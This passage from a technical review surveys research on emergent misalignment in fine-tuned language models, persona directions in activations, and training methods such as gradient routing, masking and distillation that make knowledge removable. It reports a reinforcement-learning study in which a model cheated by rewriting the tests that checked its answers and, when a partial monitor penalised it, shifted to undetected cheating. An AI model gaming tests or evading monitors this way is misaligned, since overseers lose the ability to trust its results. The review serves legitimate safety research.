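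Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. One of its features, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding this feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open models, with misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

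Nadaf identified the representation before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four fields, including code. The resulting subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.51 between fields, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

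Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the activations of the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the subspace can cause the behaviour. But after the removal, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so the procedure may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been through instruction training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pre-training created the subspace.

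The same subspace was of little use for intervening on the weights. When Nadaf blocked weight updates in these directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Subtracting the persona component from finished task vectors also failed, because that component made up only 0.3% of the weight change. Training can evidently produce the same shift in activations through other weight changes, much as an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at others.

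### Adding updates and mixing fields

If bad advice in every field pushes the model towards the same persona, the separate updates might reinforce one another. Nadaf tested this by training four LoRA adapters, one per field, adding them by task arithmetic, and comparing the result with a single adapter trained on a mixture of all four fields. Nadaf measured how much training raised the average log-probability, in nats (natural-log units), of a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts.

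The merged model's rise was 115.6 nats, a smaller rise than three of the four adapters produced on their own. So the effects of the separately trained updates were not additive, even though they pointed towards similar behaviour. The jointly trained adapter reached 128.2 nats, 12.6 more than the merged model. Nadaf takes this difference as a sign that bad examples from several fields are stronger evidence about their author than the separate updates can convey.

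That surplus is weak support for the persona account. A mixture of harmless data from four fields raised the same log-probability by 115.2 nats, so most of the increase was unrelated to bad advice. When Nadaf also accounted for the change in the probability of aligned answers, the surplus became a deficit of 9.2 nats. The actual answers differed more clearly, with 26.9% misaligned after training on the bad mixture and 1.0% after training on the harmless one. Training on bad data from single fields gave an average of 15.4%, but the difference from the mixture was not statistically significant, and code and finance together gave 41.0%. Spreading bad data over more fields did not weaken its effect, but the experiment doesn't establish that it makes the effect stronger.

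### Shared directions without a persona

Another explanation is that optimisation favours shared directions whatever they represent. In the two-weight example, s only has to lower the training error faster than d, and needs no connection with authors or intentions. Nadaf's measurements of the first training step are compatible with this explanation. The step on insecure code raised the misaligned answers more than the step on educational code, as the persona account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect. A step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than either.

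Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-code task before they became detectably misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was still aligned after 8 of 40 steps, when it had learned at least 93% of the task. This timing is a difficulty for any account in which the broad solution is the easy one, because we would expect the easy solution to appear first.

Part of the delay may come from how misalignment was measured. If training raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, a test that samples a few answers will still miss the change. Nadaf measured probabilities directly and found that the pattern of change across questions was already in place by step 20 of 375. Curvature may also contribute. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that an update can start out nearly orthogonal to the directions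 on which safe behaviour depends and still turn towards them as the gradients rotate. Hidekel and Raviv measured the same failure of the base model's gradients in CLIP.

The delay was much shorter for medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, after learning an average of 39% of the task. The study's test questions concern harm and safety, so they are closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code.

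### What counts as the task?

If the task is writing code, emergent misalignment clearly violates weight disentanglement, since the task vector changes the model's behaviour on inputs far outside that task. Yet a pair of task vectors could have a low disentanglement error and still make the model hostile to a user who says they are bored.

But the definition assumes that tasks have separate inputs. Recklessness can show in the answer to almost any prompt, so if the model has learned recklessness, the task covers nearly all inputs and the vector's effects have stayed within it. Two traits such as recklessness and formality would have the same inputs, so the definition wouldn't apply to them. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that the topic of the training examples defines the task.

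This defence can fit any result if we define the task after training as whatever changed, because every task vector is then local. The idea is useful only if we can predict before training which inputs the fine-tuning will affect.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the original model's activations on each of 822 prompts from real conversations were from its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts received less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure comes from averaging prompts in groups of up to 20 and reporting the best layer, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less accurately.

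The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as requests for code, or insecure code as requests for advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. They also found that different data can produce different misalignment directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost orthogonal. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf found one direction shared by three misaligned models, but all three had been trained on advice.

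Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona, because models told to act evil showed no consistent link between distance and harm. However, this result is an average across models that differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the prompted persona and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in that model.

Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted the network's activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, before the model had written any answer. They then approximated each test prompt's shift using the 128 main directions of the training prompts' shifts. The approximated and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token of the prompt. Test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted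 more similarly to them. This supports the idea that the network treats many apparently unrelated prompts as part of one task, although the shared shift could include changes of style as well as misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training data are too uniform for the model to learn how narrowly the new behaviour should apply. A set that contains only bad financial advice fits "give bad financial advice" and "give bad advice" equally well. The ordinary examples that Kaczér and colleagues added rule out "give bad advice", which would explain why so few of them were enough.

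## Can networks be trained so that knowledge stays separable?

Most of the methods described so far start from a trained network. Developers could instead control which examples change which weights during training, so that one body of knowledge ends up in a part of the network they can delete later. LACUNA planted details about invented people in this way, and gradient routing applies the idea to whole subjects. Gradient routing needs labels showing which examples belong to the subject, unlike OrthoReg, which shapes each task's update without reference to other tasks.

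### Reserving weights for one kind of data

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass unchanged, so the network computes its output as usual. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the program applies a mask that depends on the example. If a layer produces activations a and the mask m has entries of 0 or 1, the layer passes on

m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a),

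where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks gradients. The sum always equals a, but the error can reach earlier weights only through the entries where m is 1.

In one test, the team pre-trained a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let gradients through only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that entry was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted the gradients for those words. Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

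Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their explanation, labelled examples create features in the reserved region that are also active on related text without a label. The features reduce the error on that text, so training changes the other weights less.

A network with two weights shows the effect. Its output is (w + r)x, where x is 1 on biology text and 0 elsewhere, r is the reserved weight, and the correct output on biology text is 1. Both weights start at 0. Labelled examples change only r, while unlabelled ones change both weights equally. If half the biology text has labels, r grows twice as fast as w, and training ends at r = 2/3 and w = 1/3. Deleting r then removes two-thirds of the output. Filtering the labelled text out of the training data does worse here, because the unlabelled half is enough to bring w to 1 in a network without r.

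Absorption requires the reserved weights, r, to be active on unlabelled text. An older method, DEMix, runs only one domain's module at a time, so r would be switched off on unlabelled biology text and w would learn everything. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing, DEMix and filtering on a small model trained on children's stories, which was supposed to forget stories mentioning trees or forests. Deleting DEMix's module worked only when every such story was labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing made the model forget more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

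The damage to general performance was large in a model with 0.7 billion weights, where the team routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the model had clearly been using them for much more than virology. Brief training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two virology examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, compared with 0.03 on web text.

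### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for that knowledge. They then treated three classes of article differently during training.

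| Articles | Forward pass | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Normal | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the others | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| The remaining 90% of the others, treated as unlabelled | Normal | All weights |

The second class trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero when training ends. Absorption matters for the third class because it may contain biology that the labels missed.

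The new method stops updates to the weights directly, whereas Cloud's version stops gradients at the activations. Stopping them there distorts the gradients for earlier layers, and biology text can still change the matrices that write each block's output to the residual stream.

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories, left some of the Spanish unlabelled, and then deleted the reserved weights. They defined leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to perform as well in Spanish as the remaining weights, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. After training with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the remaining weights performed as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering always has a leakage of 100% under this definition. In the largest model, which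 had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

The gradients partly support the explanation. With all masks off, Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights. But both languages updated the other weights by similar amounts, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

### The cost to other knowledge

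For biology, the team compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models had the same training budget. The table shows how much less compute, in per cent, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error, so higher numbers mean more lost knowledge.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
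|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the compute saved by skipping biology to train on other articles. The weak filter looks like the better choice here, since it removes nearly as much biology with a much smaller downside. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering might be practical in this setting, but argue that larger models could learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses.

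Knowledge deleted by masking was relatively hard to restore. The team fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. This took 350 steps after masking or strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering, and only 50 after RMU, a standard unlearning method that pushes a trained model's activations on the unwanted text towards a random direction.

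A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so the team repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general error was about the same as the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. Its biology error fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

The masked model may also have had little biology knowledge to remove. Even with its reserved weights in place, it was 85% behind the unfiltered model on biology, by the same compute measure. A looser version reserved more neurons and let biology text update some shared weights. It was 30% behind before deletion and 88% behind afterwards, while the strict version was 99% behind after deletion. A developer who wants both a full model and a restricted one from a single training run therefore has to accept less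 complete removal.

### Larger models and more domains

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module for each subject to every layer. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module and updated the shared weights about half the time. When the subject labels were complete, this one model closely matched five separately trained models, each with different subjects filtered out of its training data, and used a fifth of their total training compute.

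When half the labels were missing, GRAM's error on the removed subjects equalled that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training. For filtering, the figure was 85%. General language ability accounts for much of GRAM's 60%. In a test on synthetic stories, a model that had never seen one of the categories still reached 65% on that category.

Adapters can also keep subjects apart. When the labels were complete, Roland and colleagues got results about as good by training a base model without the four subjects, freezing it, and training one LoRA adapter per subject. But performance generally fell when they added several adapters at once, much as it does in merging. GRAM's modules worked well together even though the model had never trained with all of them active, and the team doesn't know why.

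As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects also grew, and GRAM stayed close to the filtered models throughout. This is much better evidence about scale than the earlier experiments give, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. The team also didn't test whether instruction training would weaken the separation.

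Developers can also add the removable part after pre-training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. They used a monitor that detected only one way of cheating. When they penalised the answers it flagged, the model switched to an undetected method in about 26% of its answers. When they instead let flagged answers update only a removable adapter, and deleted that adapter after training, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training.

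### Testing whether entanglement causes damage

Unlearning methods applied to already trained models often damage knowledge that should stay. The usual explanation is that this knowledge is entangled with what is being forgotten, but earlier studies tested this by changing the data to be forgotten or the unlearning algorithm. Neither approach isolates the effect of entanglement, because data that overlaps more with other knowledge may be harder to forget for other reasons, and one algorithm may outperform another for reasons unrelated to overlap.

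Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and algorithms fixed. They trained six models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. They did not delete the reserved weights. As masking increased, the final-layer activations for biology articles became more distinct from those for other articles on three measures. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%.

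The team then applied three unlearning methods without giving them any information about the reserved weights. The table compares the most separated models with the one trained without masking, when each method had raised the error on biology by 0.4.

| Method | What it does | Damage to other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the error on biology and lowers it on other text | About 4 times lower |
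| RMU | Pushes activations on biology text towards random directions | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while moving the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower |

Gradient ascent gave the clearest result. For weight divergence, the differences were within the margin of error. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. On medicine, chemistry and environment, the damage from gradient ascent was again about four times lower, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

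Wybitul and colleagues point out that their training method may change more than entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in fewer weights, so the experiment doesn't fully separate entanglement from location. Judging by the results of Shilov and colleagues, the most heavily masked models probably also started with less knowledge of biology. A rise of 0.4 in the error may therefore represent different amounts of forgetting in different models, even though the team measured it from each model's starting point.

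Still, the experiment rules out differences in data or algorithm as the explanation. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* found no benefit from giving an algorithm the location of the knowledge, but the two results are compatible, because separation can help even an algorithm that isn't given the location.

### Damage near the removed examples

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) studied which examples a model predicts worse after unlearning. They compared each prediction with that of a model retrained from scratch without the removed data, because such retraining also legitimately changes some predictions.

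In linear regression, the pattern follows from a short calculation. Suppose the program unlearns an example x_f by gradient ascent, which raises the error on it. Each step moves the weights along x_f, so the prediction for another example x_q changes in proportion to x_qᵀx_f. Compared with retraining, the expected squared error on a kept example rises by approximately

c σ² (x_qᵀx_f)².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c does not depend on x_q. The harm to an example with an overlap of 0.6 is therefore 36 times the harm to one with an overlap of 0.1. ROME's side effects depend on a similar overlap between keys.

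The team found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained an image classifier on 100 categories and then tried to remove half of its pictures of couches. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | All kept pictures | Kept couches | Removed couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Random labels for removed pictures | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 |
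| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 |

After gradient ascent, the network's accuracy was 1.3 points lower than the retrained model's on all the kept pictures, but 33 points lower on the kept couches. Dolgova and Stich attribute this partly to unsuitable targets. The retrained model still recognises nearly half the removed couches because it has seen other couches, so training towards random labels pushes the network away from what it should predict. Training on the kept pictures as well can correct the network's answers on those pictures, but not necessarily on new ones that resemble the removed couches.

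Their remedy is the local teacher in the last row. It is a small network trained only on the kept pictures most similar to the removed ones, and its predictions for the removed pictures replace the random labels. This brought the classifier much closer to retraining, although its accuracy on new pictures of couches was 43.0%, compared with 49.6% for the retrained classifier. These experiments cover only image classifiers.

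### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce another network's outputs, can make unlearning harder to reverse even if no weights were reserved during training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with a model of 100 million weights that knew English and Korean. They trained it until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model that had seen only English, yet it still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialised network trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

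In the earlier network f = u·v·x, lowering v hid a fact but left the raised u in place. A fresh network trained only on that network's outputs does not inherit the raised u.

In practice there is no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the result. This slowed relearning for all three methods they tried, though less when the original unlearning had worked badly. They also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which starts distillation from

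(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights. A larger α damages the old weights more, which makes relearning slower but distillation longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88%, which the team attributes to distilling on very little data. Distillation also doesn't repair the damage that unlearning does to neighbouring knowledge, because the new network copies those errors too.

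### Knowledge without a clean boundary

Gradient routing requires someone to choose the domains before the model learns them. That is feasible for virology, but a developer can't reserve a module for every fact that might later need correcting. Roland and colleagues separated up to 20 categories of synthetic stories. They also mention a concurrent method that isolates many individual facts, though it was tested at only one model size.

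Choosing a boundary is harder when skills overlap. Cloud and colleagues note that ordinary biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. If two skills depend on the same knowledge, deleting that knowledge harms both, however the network stores it. At best, routing might preserve more useful knowledge for the same amount of removal. The remaining damage can still be large, as in the Wikipedia model's 38% loss on related subjects.

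A trait such as recklessness is not tied to one topic, so labelling by topic would not isolate it. Labelling individual answers, as in the cheating experiment, may suit such traits better, but that experiment tested only cheating that a monitor could partly recognise.
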